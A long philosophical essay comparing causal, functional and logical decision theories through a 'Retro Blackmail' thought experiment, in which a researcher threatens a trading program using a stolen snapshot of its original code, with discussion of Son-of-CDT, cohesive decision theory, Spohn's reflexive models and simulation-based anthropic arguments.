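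Schwarz's case Procreation is a problem for anyone who treats present choices as bearing on past ones in this way. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory advised against children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory tells him to have children, and he is miserable, even though his existence was never in doubt. One commenter on the blog replied that the father can't have faced exactly the same choice, or he too would have needed a father's choice to explain his own. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe that he did. Neither Schwarz nor his critics have analyzed the example in a formal version of the theory, because no complete one exists. But the case is a poor guide to one in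 which a researcher studies the agent's code to predict this very decision, because the father wasn't predicting his son.

### A flaw, or a bad position

Critics of CDT can easily argue that, in ordinary blackmail, the agent itself would have paid to be bound to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. This argument doesn't apply to Retro Blackmail, because CDT has not recommended binding at any time since the agent started running. The agent declines the patch in the morning and pays the researcher in the afternoon, for the same reason each time.

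Soares replies that this makes the flaw worse. An agent that can modify itself will repair only what is a fault by its own standard. Vulnerability to snapshot-based threats isn't a fault by CDT's standard, so the agent leaves it in place, however clever it is.

A causal theorist can ask by what standard this *is* a flaw. The critics judge by how much money the agent ends up with. Schwarz replies that decision theorists have long accepted that it is sometimes better to be irrational. He imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no prospect of anything similar happening again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. He finds this insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He thinks that, in general, how you got into a situation has no bearing on what you should do in it. The same goes for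 the trading agent at the time of the rewrite. Somebody already had the code of a program that pays, and the agent couldn't get it back, so it made the best of a bad position.

The $1 demand makes refusal look sillier than it usually would. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an LDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million by mistake; otherwise it pays like anyone else. When a commenter raised this point in 2022, Schwarz agreed that LDT may recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. He held, correctly, that some blackmailers are reliable enough for the example to work. But intuitions about blackmailers who make one mistake in a million are weak evidence. In Retro Blackmail the demand is two-thirds of the damage, and refusing is the better policy even against a mediocre predictor.

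Schwarz also disputes the scoring. Among agents facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do better. Functional decision theorists do better only if one also counts the threats they never receive. He accepts that it makes sense to count these, at least where they result from the agent's own dispositions, and says that the question is then which agent an engineer should build.

That concession covers Retro Blackmail. The researcher reads the original code, which the engineer determined by writing it. A perfectly causal engineer who foresaw the theft would therefore write a program that patches itself. The agent, however, can't affect what its original code was. Causal theorists can therefore say that the engineer built the wrong agent and that the agent then chose correctly.

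Defenders of functional decision theory answer that a fair problem is one in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand, and that their theory seems to do at least as well as its rivals in all such problems. Schwarz thinks this begs the question. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which is outside the agent's control. She can say the same about the threat, where the outcome also depends on what is in the stolen code. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his own view from neutral premises either. Neither side disputes that the CDT agent will decline the patch, get the virus, and lose $100 million.

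Schwarz would rather change what agents want than how they choose. A CDT agent with enough pride refuses blackmailers because it hates giving in, and its blackmailers can see that it will refuse. In Retro Blackmail, pride would work if the agent minded giving in by more than the equivalent of $50 million, since refusing would then be the lesser loss even with the virus already released. But the pride has to be in the original code, or the researcher has to be able to predict it from that code. A CDT agent without pride, if offered it at the time of the rewrite, will do the calculation with r and decline, because it judges pride by its present preferences, as it would any other patch.

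### Commitments made whatever the target is like

Suppose the researcher releases his virus against every rich trading program he can find. He has a copy of this agent's code but has never opened it, so the agent's disposition at any stage had no influence on the attack. By any of these theories, the patch now costs $50 million, and an LDT agent will decline the patch and pay.

This case differs from a threat that nobody can call off, though the two are easily confused. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher can't recall the virus once he has released it, and he no longer responds to anything. But he released it because he expected payment, so his threat was responsive when he made it, and a predictable refuser would never have received it. The target has to ask why the threatener committed himself, because it learns very little from the fact that he can't back out now.

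Often the target won't know whether the person holding the snapshot would release the virus regardless. Let u be the probability that he would, and suppose that otherwise he reads the code accurately. For an agent that predictably patches itself, such attacks cost as much as attacks made by mistake, so patching is still the better policy as long as u is below two-thirds. At u = 20%, patching costs $30 million on average, compared with $100 million for not patching. The CDT agent still won't patch, because it compares the options with the chance of the virus held constant, and patching always comes out worse on that comparison.

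Some threats are aimed at a type of agent rather than an individual. For example, a researcher who cares only about his average return might attack every program from a certain maker if more than 60% of them pay. A single program that patches itself to refuse barely changes that percentage, so it still gets the virus. But if all the programs reason alike, whatever procedure leads one to accept the patch leads them all to accept it, and the attacks stop. An LDT agent in this position needs to know how many of the others decide as it does, and it should pay if only a few do.

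Even LDT agents pay people who would have attacked them regardless, so a blackmailer who has read an agent's code has a motive to claim that he hasn't. An agent that believed him would pay, and he could learn that from its code too.

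## Whether the limit is set by time, causation or information

Son-of-CDT refuses some blackmailers and pays others, and people often use the date of the self-modification to separate the two groups. *Decision Theories*, an introductory post linked to on the forum LessWrong by March 2012, describes an agent X that starts out with CDT and rewrites itself. The new X "will only care about other agents' decisions made after X self-modified". A rewrite can affect some later decisions, but not all. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher decides whether to release the virus after the agent has had its chance to rewrite itself, yet the agent still treats his decision as one it cannot influence.

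### Three ways to draw the line

Call another party's decision *open* if the rewritten agent counts it among the things its policy can influence, and *fixed* if it doesn't. The agent has a reason to refuse a blackmailer whose decision is open, since refusing may deter him. If his decision is fixed, the agent pays whenever paying costs less than the damage. At least three tests could decide which decisions are open:

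- Timing: a decision is open if the other party makes it after the rewrite.
- Causation: a decision is open if it depends causally on the rewrite.
- Version: a decision is open if the other party's information describes the new agent, and fixed if it describes the old one.

The three criteria mostly agree in everyday life, because effects come after their causes and a change in somebody usually affects how others act only once they learn of it. To see where the criteria differ, suppose again that the agent rewrites itself at 7am. One blackmailer issues his threat at 6:30am, knowing only the old agent. Another issues his at 9am, relying on a copy of the agent from 6am. A third also issues his at 9am, after inspecting the program that is running at 8am. Finally, the crew of a space station ten light-minutes away decide at 7:05am whether to seize the agent's cargo. News of the rewrite can't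 reach them before 7:10am, because nothing travels faster than light.

| Case | Timing | Causation | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat issued before the rewrite | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Threat issued afterwards from an old snapshot | Open | Fixed | Fixed |
| Threat issued afterwards by someone who inspects the new agent | Open | Open | Open |
| Later decision that no signal can reach in time | Open | Fixed | Depends on what the crew know |

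A CDT agent will install a program that follows the causation column, because its choice of program can't influence the 6:30am threat, the 6am copy or the crew's decision.

The conclusion about the 6:30am threat applies only to the blackmailer's decision to issue it. If he waits until noon to decide whether to carry it out, and looks at the new program first, the program can still affect that second decision, and refusing may lead him to drop the threat. Refusing can't have this effect in the researcher's case, because the researcher can't call back the virus.

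Arbital's example of two predictors, one with a scan from 6am and the other with a scan from 8am, shows that the version test has to depend on which version an observer examined. This is because someone with a good enough 6am scan knows as much about the new program as someone who has read it.

### Decisions beyond the reach of any signal

The space station is a bad case for the timing test because, according to relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which of the two events came first. Somebody flying from the agent towards the station at more than half the speed of light would conclude that the crew decided before the rewrite.

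The version test also fails in some cases. If a ship took a copy of the old agent to the station years ago, the crew's information describes the old version and the test gives the right answer. But suppose engineers there have never heard of the agent and happen to have written exactly the program that it installs at 7am. Their source code is a perfect description of the new agent, so the test counts their program's choices as open. A CDT agent still treats these choices as fixed, since they would be the same whatever it installed.

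According to Arbital's entry on Son-of-CDT, the new agent acts as if it controls things that are logically correlated with its actions, but only if they are also causally downstream of its creation. The engineers' program is logically correlated with the agent's actions but is not downstream of its creation, so Son-of-CDT would defect against it in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An updateless agent has no such causal requirement and would cooperate, provided it knew the two programs were the same.

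Isolation can prevent the rewrite from affecting people just as distance can. If a committee has been locked in a room without a telephone since 6am, the rewrite cannot affect it until somebody opens the door.

### Where the causal test came from

In the comments on *Decision Theories*, a reader proposed the causal test. The reader guessed that time matters less than whether other agents' decisions depend causally on the physical event of X's deciding to rewrite itself, and gave the example of decisions made too far away for any signal to reach. The post's author agreed at once, explaining that they had made the sentence about time slightly less accurate so that novices could follow it more easily. The reader then asked whether the author understood the effect well enough to be so sure, since the suggestion came from an intuitive picture of what matters in CDT, not from technical understanding.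 The author conceded that they didn't really understand the effect yet, but thought the suggestion appeared valid informally.

The reader had also noticed that, oddly, the agent can treat two people differently even when they hold the same correct beliefs about it. Suppose Ruth and Tom each copy the agent at 6:59am. Ruth works out from her copy what the agent will become, including how it will treat each kind of blackmailer, and decides on that basis whether to threaten it. Tom doesn't examine his copy, but he watches the new agent deal with other people for a month and works out the same things. The agent will pay Ruth and refuse Tom, so only Ruth sends a demand. It treats them differently because a different program would have changed the behavior Tom saw but not the copy Ruth examined.

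A remark by Gary Drescher, reported by Arbital, makes this seem even odder. By raising your hand today, you settle whether a proposition about the universe a billion years ago was true, namely that its state then would lead, under physical law, to your raising your hand now. In the same sense, an agent that installs a refusal at 7am settles whether Ruth's copy was the code of an agent that would go on to refuse. A CDT agent can accept all this, but when it considers installing something else, it holds the contents of her copy fixed and imagines that the same code led to a different result.

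The limit depends on whether the other party would have decided differently if the agent had installed a different program. It isn't enough for his decision to depend causally on the rewrite. Suppose a blackmailer waits until he sees the agent's machines restart at 7am, then acts on his copy of the agent from 6am. Without the rewrite, the machines wouldn't have restarted and he wouldn't have made the threat. But they would have restarted whichever program the agent was installing, so the restart gives the agent no reason to install a refusal, though it may give the agent a reason not to restart.

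Even then, a decision to make a threat can depend causally on some features of the new program and not on others. If the new program's trading ruins the researcher, and he relies on his old copy to blackmail the agent and recover the money, the agent should count the threat as an effect of how it trades. It still won't count the threat as an effect of how it answers blackmailers, because he used the copy to predict its answer.

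With this repair, the causal test is better supported than the two commenters claimed, because it follows from the way CDT ranks options once the agent has a causal graph. Soares and Fallenstein describe the limit in terms of time, saying that the new program does badly in Newcomb-like problems that "began" before the rewrite. But they explain Retro Blackmail in terms of causation, because the instance that the researcher reasons about is disconnected from the agent. They argue this in prose and don't prove a theorem.

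The causal test has a weakness, because its result depends on the causal graph the agent draws. An agent that suspects it may be a simulation the researcher is running from the old code would draw an arrow from its own choice to his prediction, and so would treat the prediction as partly open to its influence. The test still applies, but two CDT agents with different beliefs about where they are will get different answers from it.

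### Old code that someone reads late

The agent in Counterfactual Blackmail protects itself by acting before the researcher gets its code. But an agent can still be vulnerable to somebody who first looks at it after it rewrites itself. Suppose an agent rewrites itself at 7am and two thieves break in at 8am. One copies the running program, and the other takes a backup tape from 6am. Both then read their copies for the first time, and make their predictions and threats afterwards. The agent's choice at 7am determines what is in the first thief's copy but has no effect on the tape.

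Arbital is slightly off in describing the new program as using LDT where others might predict it from information about its code that they gained after 7am. This description works for Arbital's scans, because each scan records the agent as it is at that moment. But the thief with the tape also gains his information after 7am, and a CDT agent would treat the thief's decision as fixed.

The date on which a correlation forms can also be a poor guide to whether Son-of-CDT will cooperate. Suppose that at 8am the agent and a stranger's program both study the same book on bargaining and come to reason alike. Their correlation is new, but it comes from the book, and the stranger's program would have learned the same lessons whatever the agent had installed at 7am. Son-of-CDT therefore defects if the two then play a Prisoner's Dilemma without inspecting each other.

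To protect itself from a snapshot, then, the agent has to act before the snapshot is taken. It can't do this for its original code, because it can't do anything until that code exists. Soares and Fallenstein therefore say that the problem arises for causal counterfactuals constructed at any time from the agent's inception onward. An agent that rewrites itself in its first microsecond is no better protected against a holder of the original code than one that waits a year. It could try to erase the tape, and CDT would count this as an effect on what the thief reads. But erasing a copy isn't self-modification, and the agent would have to reach every copy.

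### Observers who know both versions

Many blackmailers would have both an old copy of the agent and some knowledge of the new one. The causal test then depends on what the blackmailer would have done if the new agent had looked different.

Suppose the threatener predicts the agent's answer from his 6am copy, then checks his prediction against the program running at 8am, and makes the threat only if both indicate that the agent will pay. His decision still depends on the 8am program, so the agent has a reason to install a refusal for people like him. If he predicts well, he foresees this from the 6am copy, and the check only confirms his prediction. He therefore loses the payment because he is willing to check, even though he never learns anything from checking.

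If the blackmailer had been certain not to look at the new copy of the agent, his decision would have been fixed and the agent would have paid. A blackmailer who understands a CDT agent therefore does best to study the old copy and avoid the new one. He can work this out from the old copy, so the agent can't influence his resolve not to look any more than it can influence the old copy itself.

The case is different if he reads the new program first and then decides to disregard it. He might read it at 8am, find that it pays people who have seen only the old code, and pose as one of them. His threat then depends on that exception. A program that required better proof from anyone claiming to have seen only the old code might have deterred him, so the agent has a reason at 7am to install one.

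If the threatener has only partial knowledge of the new program, the answer is a matter of degree. He might skim a few pages of the code, or hear a rumor that the agent has become stubborn, and give up his plan only some of the time. Whether to refuse him then depends on how much the new program affects his decision and on what is at stake.

### What the agent has to find out

All this makes Son-of-CDT's rule hard to apply. The agent needs to know which version of itself the blackmailer studied, whether he has checked again since, and what he would have done if he had seen a different version. It may not be able to learn this from the blackmailer's letter, since Ruth and Tom could write identical ones.

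A program can act only on what it observes, so in practice the exception has to be a rule about evidence, such as paying when there is good enough proof that the threat rests on an old copy alone. A blackmailer can easily show that he has the old code by sending it with his demand, but it is harder to show that he has never looked at the new code. A strict standard of proof discourages impostors who have read the new code. But genuine holders of old copies who can't meet the standard go unpaid and do their damage, and by the agent's reckoning the standard did nothing to deter them. The agent has to balance these two effects when it writes the rule.

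The sorting also applies beyond threats. Arbital describes a voter who resembles 900 others in how they decide whether to vote, and argues that she should picture all of them choosing together. Son-of-CDT would count only those whose choices depend on the program it installed. It would leave out people who resemble it because they had the same teachers before the rewrite, and it may not know which people those are.

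This gets harder with time, because the agent's successors keep the original cutoff. A successor built decades later would need records of the first rewrite and some way to tell whether what people know about it comes from before or after that rewrite. By then, people would have spent years combining old copies with new observations. An LDT agent can ignore the date on a copy, but it still has to work out whether the blackmailer would have left it alone if it were going to refuse.

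## Versions of causal decision theory said to honour earlier commitments

Several philosophers have proposed versions of CDT under which an agent acts as it would earlier have committed itself to act, whether or not it made the commitment. These versions handle many predictions that ordinary CDT handles badly, but most of them still fail when the prediction is based on a snapshot of the agent's original code. A version that succeeded in that case would let an agent refuse the researcher in Retro Blackmail without giving up causal reasoning for LDT.

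### The plan the agent would have chosen at the start

When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of those who took one box were reasoning evidentially. Many argued from the value of committing to one box, and agreed that their argument also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where evidential decision theory recommends taking both.

Meacham turns a similar idea into an exact rule, cohesive decision theory, which his 2009 draft calls committal decision theory. An agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start, had it been able to. The rule ranks comprehensive strategies by

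CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

The sum runs over every way w the world could turn out. The agent's initial utility for w is iu(w), and ic(w : S) is its initial credence in w, supposing that it follows strategy S. In the causal version, ic(w : S) is its initial credence that w would come about if it followed S. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act that this strategy assigns to its present problem.

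An agent can follow this rule without willpower, foresight or any earlier plan. It can still act on what it has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts depending on the agent's current beliefs. The agent uses its initial beliefs only to rank the strategies. People asked Meacham why an agent should defer even that far to beliefs it has since improved on. He answered that if they assume the reasonable act is the one standard decision theory prescribes, they are assuming what they need to show.

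Soares and Fallenstein discuss an updateless variant of CDT that works in nearly the same way and still pays in Retro Blackmail. They point out that an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that reacts to its observations, while the reverse isn't true. But they regard choosing policies as only one of two ideas behind Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. The variant lacks the other, which is to treat a choice as fixing the output of an algorithm.

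An agent that uses Meacham's formula pays too. A cohesive agent ranks its strategies as of its first moment. If v is its probability that the researcher will release the virus, refusing him has an expected cost of $150 million × v, and paying has an expected cost of $100 million × v. The original code already exists, so the agent uses the same v for both strategies and prefers to pay.

Different initial beliefs don't make the agent refuse. Meacham suggests that ic could be the agent's actual first credences, the credences it ought to have with no evidence at all, or the initial credences of an ideal subject in its position. These may give different values of v, but the agent will still use one value for both strategies. To make it refuse, one has to change what it supposes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*,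 mention that an agent could take a standpoint before its birth and imagine that it can alter its own genes. From such a standpoint the original code is an effect of the choice, and refusing is best. But the agent never had that power, so it would be honouring a commitment that its programmers could have made for it.

Meacham says that rules like his avoid the objection that causal reasoners end up poor in Newcomb's problem. The causal version can't avoid it when the predictor acts before the agent is born. His rule prescribes whatever a causal agent would bind herself to do, and in that case she would still take both boxes.

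Cohesive CDT protects an agent from more snapshots than Son-of-CDT does. Suppose an agent starts running at midnight and can rewrite itself at 7am. If it starts with ordinary CDT, anyone who scans it before 7am can exploit it permanently. A cohesive agent follows the strategy that was best at midnight, when a 6am scan was still in the future, so it refuses the demands of anyone holding that scan. It remains exposed only to people whose knowledge of it comes from the original code or from before it ran.

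The theory is still causal, since it changes only the time from which the agent judges consequences. But an ordinary CDT agent has no reason to adopt it at 7am, because the agent would have to refuse the holder of the 6am scan and sees no gain in refusing. The agent would rather use Meacham's formula with its own 7am credences in place of its initial ones, which amounts to Son-of-CDT. The two theories coincide only for an agent that rewrites itself the moment it starts.

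### Spohn's argument for taking one box

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had fervently defended taking both boxes since 1978, as he recalls in *Dependency Equilibria*. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal theorists should take only one.

Ordinary CDT ignores the causes of the agent's act. Spohn's argument starts from these causes, which are the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Together they make up its *decision situation*. A *reflexive decision model* adds the decision situation to the causal graph, with an arrow from it to the act. The agent can then ask which decision situation has the best effects, as well as which act is best given the situation it is in.

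In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may be responding to the same state of mind that later produces the choice. If so, that state causes both the choice and the contents of box B, and a state that leads to taking one box has better effects than one that leads to taking both. Spohn applies the same reasoning to the toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you a large sum if you intend tonight to drink a mildly poisonous liquid tomorrow. You keep the money even if you don't drink. An ordinary causal reasoner knows she will have no reason to drink when the time comes, so she can't form the intention. According to Spohn, a reflexive model makes it rational to drink the toxin and to take one box, without "causal mystery".

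The argument works only if the decision situation comes before the prediction, and Neal objects to this assumption. As he reads Spohn, people who first consider the question after the prediction had still decided before it, because considering the question only reveals a view they already held. Neal thinks this contradicts common sense, since people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one.

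His objection is weaker against a program. The trading agent can reconsider repeatedly, but if it is deterministic, its original code and inputs determine its final decision. Whether Spohn's argument leads it to accept the patch in Retro Blackmail depends on what one takes its decision situation to be.

If the decision situation is the agent's state when it gets the chance to patch itself, that state comes after the theft of the code and has no effect on the researcher's prediction. The patch then costs $50 million × v as before, and the agent declines it. If the decision situation is instead a disposition already in the original code, it causes both the prediction and the choice about the patch. A disposition to accept the patch has better effects, so the agent accepts it.

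The agent does better if it treats the decision as made in the original code, but then it is evaluating something it can no longer affect. Its deliberation can only reveal which disposition the code had.

Other writers tend to classify Spohn's theory with LDT. Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn and Yudkowsky with independently discovering the second of Dai's two ideas. Cooper and colleagues list him among people who use a framework like CDT's but treat the agent as upstream of the prediction, with a causal or pseudo-causal influence on it. Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, replies to Spohn with another way to justify taking one box, which explicitly adds non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

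Their classification seems right for the version that accepts the patch. The original disposition causes both the prediction and the choice in the ordinary sense, but the agent's present deliberation has no causal effect on that disposition. An ordinary CDT agent would notice this and decline to become a reflexive reasoner of that kind, for the same reason it declines the patch. But it would be willing to reason as Spohn recommends about predictions that people have yet to make.

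### Consistency over a series of choices

Newcomb Insurance, a puzzle devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, casts doubt on the idea that a causal reasoner only has to plan ahead properly and doesn't need a new rule. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) analyses a version in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing the opaque box's contents, the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

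| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The predictor is nearly always right, so the player will bet "right" when the time comes. But each plan that includes this bet leaves the player $50 worse off than the plan that reverses both choices, whatever the predictor expected. Causal theorists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem to avoid this kind of loss, and Ahmed argues that if they accept it over a sequence of choices, they have no good reason to avoid it in a single choice.

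Schwarz replies that the player never controls both choices at once. When she chooses between the boxes, she should treat her later bet like another person's act. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but this doesn't show that either of them chose badly.

In a follow-up post, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz works out which consistency principles a causal reasoner satisfies. An option is an *equilibrium* if it has the best expected causal consequences given what the agent would believe on choosing it. Permissive CDT allows an agent to choose any equilibrium. Best-equilibrium CDT, which Schwarz prefers, allows only the equilibrium with the highest expected utility given that the agent chooses it.

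Under permissive CDT, an agent that can rationally choose a plan at the start can rationally choose the rest of the plan at each later stage, provided that it learns nothing relevant on the way. Each act in the plan is also rational when considered on its own, except perhaps in some cases that Schwarz calls bizarre, where the agent doesn't know which of several acceptable options it would later pick.

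Best-equilibrium CDT satisfies neither principle. Suppose the insurance player can also choose between the boxes by tossing a coin, and the predictor can foresee the toss but not how the coin lands. The only plan she could rationally settle on in advance is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. If she makes the choices one at a time, she takes one box, bets "right" and gets $125. She should therefore turn down an offer to bind her later choice, because merely having control over both choices would have led the predictor to expect something worse.

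A reader of the blog answered with a case that also challenges permissive CDT. A player picks box A, B or C, then may pay $60 to swap it for the next box in the cycle. A reliable predictor leaves empty the box that the player will end up with, puts $100 in the next one, and puts a $100 debt in the one after that. However likely the player thinks she is to keep her box, swapping looks $40 better. She therefore pays $60 for a box she expects to be empty, although no plan that included swapping was rational at the start. Schwarz found the case worrying, but replied that it may fall outside his principles because the player has to randomise and then learns how her randomising came out.

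Neal argues that nobody could stage Newcomb Insurance without technology that simulates a person's thoughts. But a seller who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, as Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe an offer that takes money from a causal reasoner even when only 75% of the seller's predictions are right.

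On Tuesday, a buyer can purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. On Sunday, the seller puts $3 in each box that she predicts he will not buy. She leaves at most one box empty, so the buyer must think that at least one of them has a 50% chance or better of holding $3. According to CDT, buying that box has an expected profit of at least $0.50. But whichever box he buys is 75% likely to be empty, so he loses $0.25 on average. If the seller offers on Monday to cancel the sale for $0.20, a CDT buyer accepts, because he expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose more than that. He then loses $0.20 for certain, when he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

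Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer can't bind himself on Monday. Even if he could, he would still lose $0.25 on average, because he would treat Sunday's prediction as fixed and bind himself to buying the more promising box. If he could bind himself before Sunday, he would bind himself to buying nothing.

Consistency doesn't help in Retro Blackmail either, because the agent's choices there are already consistent. Schwarz's principles compare what an agent thinks of a plan at the start with what it does later, and the theft of the code comes before the start.

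If the researcher never errs, best-equilibrium CDT nevertheless recommends accepting the patch, a result Schwarz doesn't discuss. Accepting and declining are both equilibria, so an ordinary CDT agent would accept only by luck, but best-equilibrium CDT favours accepting because it is worth $0 and declining is worth −$100 million.

If the researcher releases the virus by mistake against a fraction e of the agents that patch themselves, accepting the patch is no longer an equilibrium. Some other benefit of refusing to pay, such as a reputation that deters other blackmailers, could restore the equilibrium if it is worth more than $50 million × e. At e = 1%, the benefit would have to exceed $500,000. The researcher's caution helps the agent, because if he releases the virus only when he is quite sure of payment, he should seldom release it against an agent that refuses.

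Every option that best-equilibrium CDT allows is causally best by the agent's own estimate, so in that sense the theory remains causal. But Schwarz says that one equilibrium is better than another because it brings better news about what the agent's options are. The agent therefore chooses between equilibria on evidential grounds. An ordinary CDT agent that is inclined to decline would treat this rule as another patch that would cost it up to $50 million, and would not install it.

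### Doubt about being the predictor's simulation

Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent that chooses policies acts, in a sense, as if it couldn't tell whether it is really observing the virus or is the blackmailer's prediction. Some defenders of CDT, including Neal, take that doubt literally. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if an agent in Newcomb's problem assigns a probability of one half to being the predictor's simulation, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. CDT itself is unchanged, and the agent influences either the prediction or the real choice of boxes, but never both.

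Cooper and colleagues don't discuss blackmail, and the calculations for it below are not theirs. Suppose the researcher predicts the agent by running its old code, and let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulated instance. Assume the real agent would pay if the virus came, and that a simulated agent cares about the real agent's money.

| | The agent is the simulation | The agent is real |
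|---|---|---|
| Pays | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| Refuses | 0 | −$150 million |

If a simulation pays, the real agent is attacked with the virus and then pays too. Paying therefore loses $100 million whether the agent is simulated or real. Refusing loses $150 million × (1 − s), which is less than $100 million if s is above one-third. The choice about the patch has the same payoffs and threshold. If the agent expects its real counterpart to refuse, a simulation that pays causes a loss of $150 million, and the threshold falls to one-quarter.

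Under the original assumptions, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the demand to the damage. In Mechanical Blackmail, the demand is $1,000 and the damage is $1,000,000, so the agent would refuse only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it was a simulation.

To set s, Cooper and colleagues start from a rule called Generalised Thirding, under which an agent's credence in being at some point in the story should be proportional to the expected number of instances of the agent at that point. If the researcher always runs one simulation and the agent expects to pay, one simulated agent and one real one will face the demand, so s is one-half and the agent refuses. If the researcher runs the code with probability t and otherwise only reads it, s is t / (1 + t), which exceeds one-third only if t is above one-half.

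Cooper and colleagues ask whether beliefs of this sort can always make CDT agree with the policy that would have been best to adopt beforehand. They use an evidential standard of what is best, under which every prediction varies with the policy, including predictions from an agent's original code. In their model, a policy π gives each action a probability, and other parts of the world, called dependants, act with probabilities that are functions of π. They prove that if these functions are differentiable, there are beliefs about which dependant the agent might be under which CDT accepts a policy exactly when

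∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every action a

The condition is that no small shift of probability towards any action would raise the policy's overall expected utility. The best policy always meets this condition, because otherwise a small shift would improve it.

Other policies can satisfy it too. One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a woman's twin must choose twice, with no memory of having chosen before. Under one assumption about how the twins' choices are related, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is the best policy and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is the worst. CDT accepts both, and it also accepts always defecting.

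The proof also requires the functions describing how the world responds to the policy to be differentiable. If they are only continuous, Cooper and colleagues can only approach the best policy through a series of approximations. If a function jumps, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs make the best policy acceptable under CDT. Beliefs are reasonable, roughly, if the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of itself and gives no credence to situations that can't arise. Cooper and colleagues also assume that dependants randomise independently each time they act, and show that they can't drop this assumption.

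A very cautious blackmailer may respond with such a jump. Suppose the researcher can read from the code the exact probability that the agent will pay, and releases the virus only if that probability is above 95%. If the agent is certain to pay, making it slightly less likely to pay would not change his decision. The agent therefore treats itself as real, and CDT permits paying. CDT also permits refusing. If he instead runs the code once and acts on the result, refusing is the only policy that satisfies the condition.

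The argument faces a bigger problem if the researcher reads the code without running it, because the agent then cannot be a simulation. In that case s is zero, and the agent pays. Since the researcher can predict a CDT agent from the theory alone, his best strategy is to avoid running the code and make sure the agent knows this.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, because it could treat anything that will act exactly as it does as an exact copy, whatever is going on inside the predictor. Their most general result doesn't mention simulations. But on this view, an agent reading a blackmail letter must give some credence to being a line of reasoning in the researcher's notebook. The agent would still choose by causal consequences, but its beliefs about what it is would make it consider the link between its choice and the prediction,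 which ordinary CDT ignores. A CDT agent that is sure it is real has no reason to install such beliefs, since they would lead it to accept the patch.

Even if a researcher does run the code, the agent may not doubt that it is real. Cooper and colleagues note that in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, a difference in shoe colour can be enough to make CDT defect again, because each twin then knows which one she is. A researcher with an old snapshot has to invent everything the agent has seen since he took it. If he does this badly, the real agent can tell that it is real, and pays. His simulation may still be good enough to predict that the agent will pay.

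The calculation also depends on what a simulated agent wants. If it wants the largest possible balance in the real trading account, it has a reason to refuse to pay. If each instance cares only about the balance it sees, a simulated agent will pay to protect its simulated balance, and the researcher will release the real virus.

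## Acting on commitments one should have made earlier

Cohesive decision theory recommends paying the researcher in Retro Blackmail because it evaluates strategies from the agent's first moment, when the original code already exists. An obvious fix is to evaluate them from an even earlier point. *Retroactive commitment* means acting as if one had made a commitment at an earlier time. An agent that does this refuses to pay the researcher because an earlier self should have committed it to refusing. If the researcher can predict this habit from the original code, he doesn't release the virus.

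No version of the agent existed before its original code, so it has to imagine an earlier self to deal with the researcher. A contributor to an online discussion of Retro Blackmail suggested doing whatever a CDT agent would have wished to precommit to before the universe began, if it had magically been able to do so without giving anything up. From that standpoint, as from one before the agent's birth, the original code counts as an effect of the choice.

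A critic in the same discussion replied that some correlations have no common cause, however far back one looks. The critic gave the example of two alien species that independently write similar AIs, which resembles the case of the engineers on the distant space station. The proposer accepted that such AIs would defect against each other unless they could read each other's code and found it identical. This limit matters little for snapshots, because a snapshot and the agent it describes both come from the agent's original code.

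### The great commitment

Another forum proposal is to make a single "great commitment" now, resolving once and for all to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Its proponent doesn't claim that the resulting acts are rational, leaving that word to causal theorists, but says that people who have made the commitment act out of loyalty to their past selves.

The philosopher Will MacAskill's Bomb case is a severe test of that loyalty. In the proponent's version, the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box will cover his living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left box is harmless if empty, but he can see a bomb in it that will burn him to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there if she expected him to go right, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Judged in advance, a policy of going left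 whatever he sees saves hours of cleaning in exchange for a minute risk of a horrible death. Someone who would have accepted that risk in advance, and who honours the great commitment, therefore takes the left box even though he can see the bomb.

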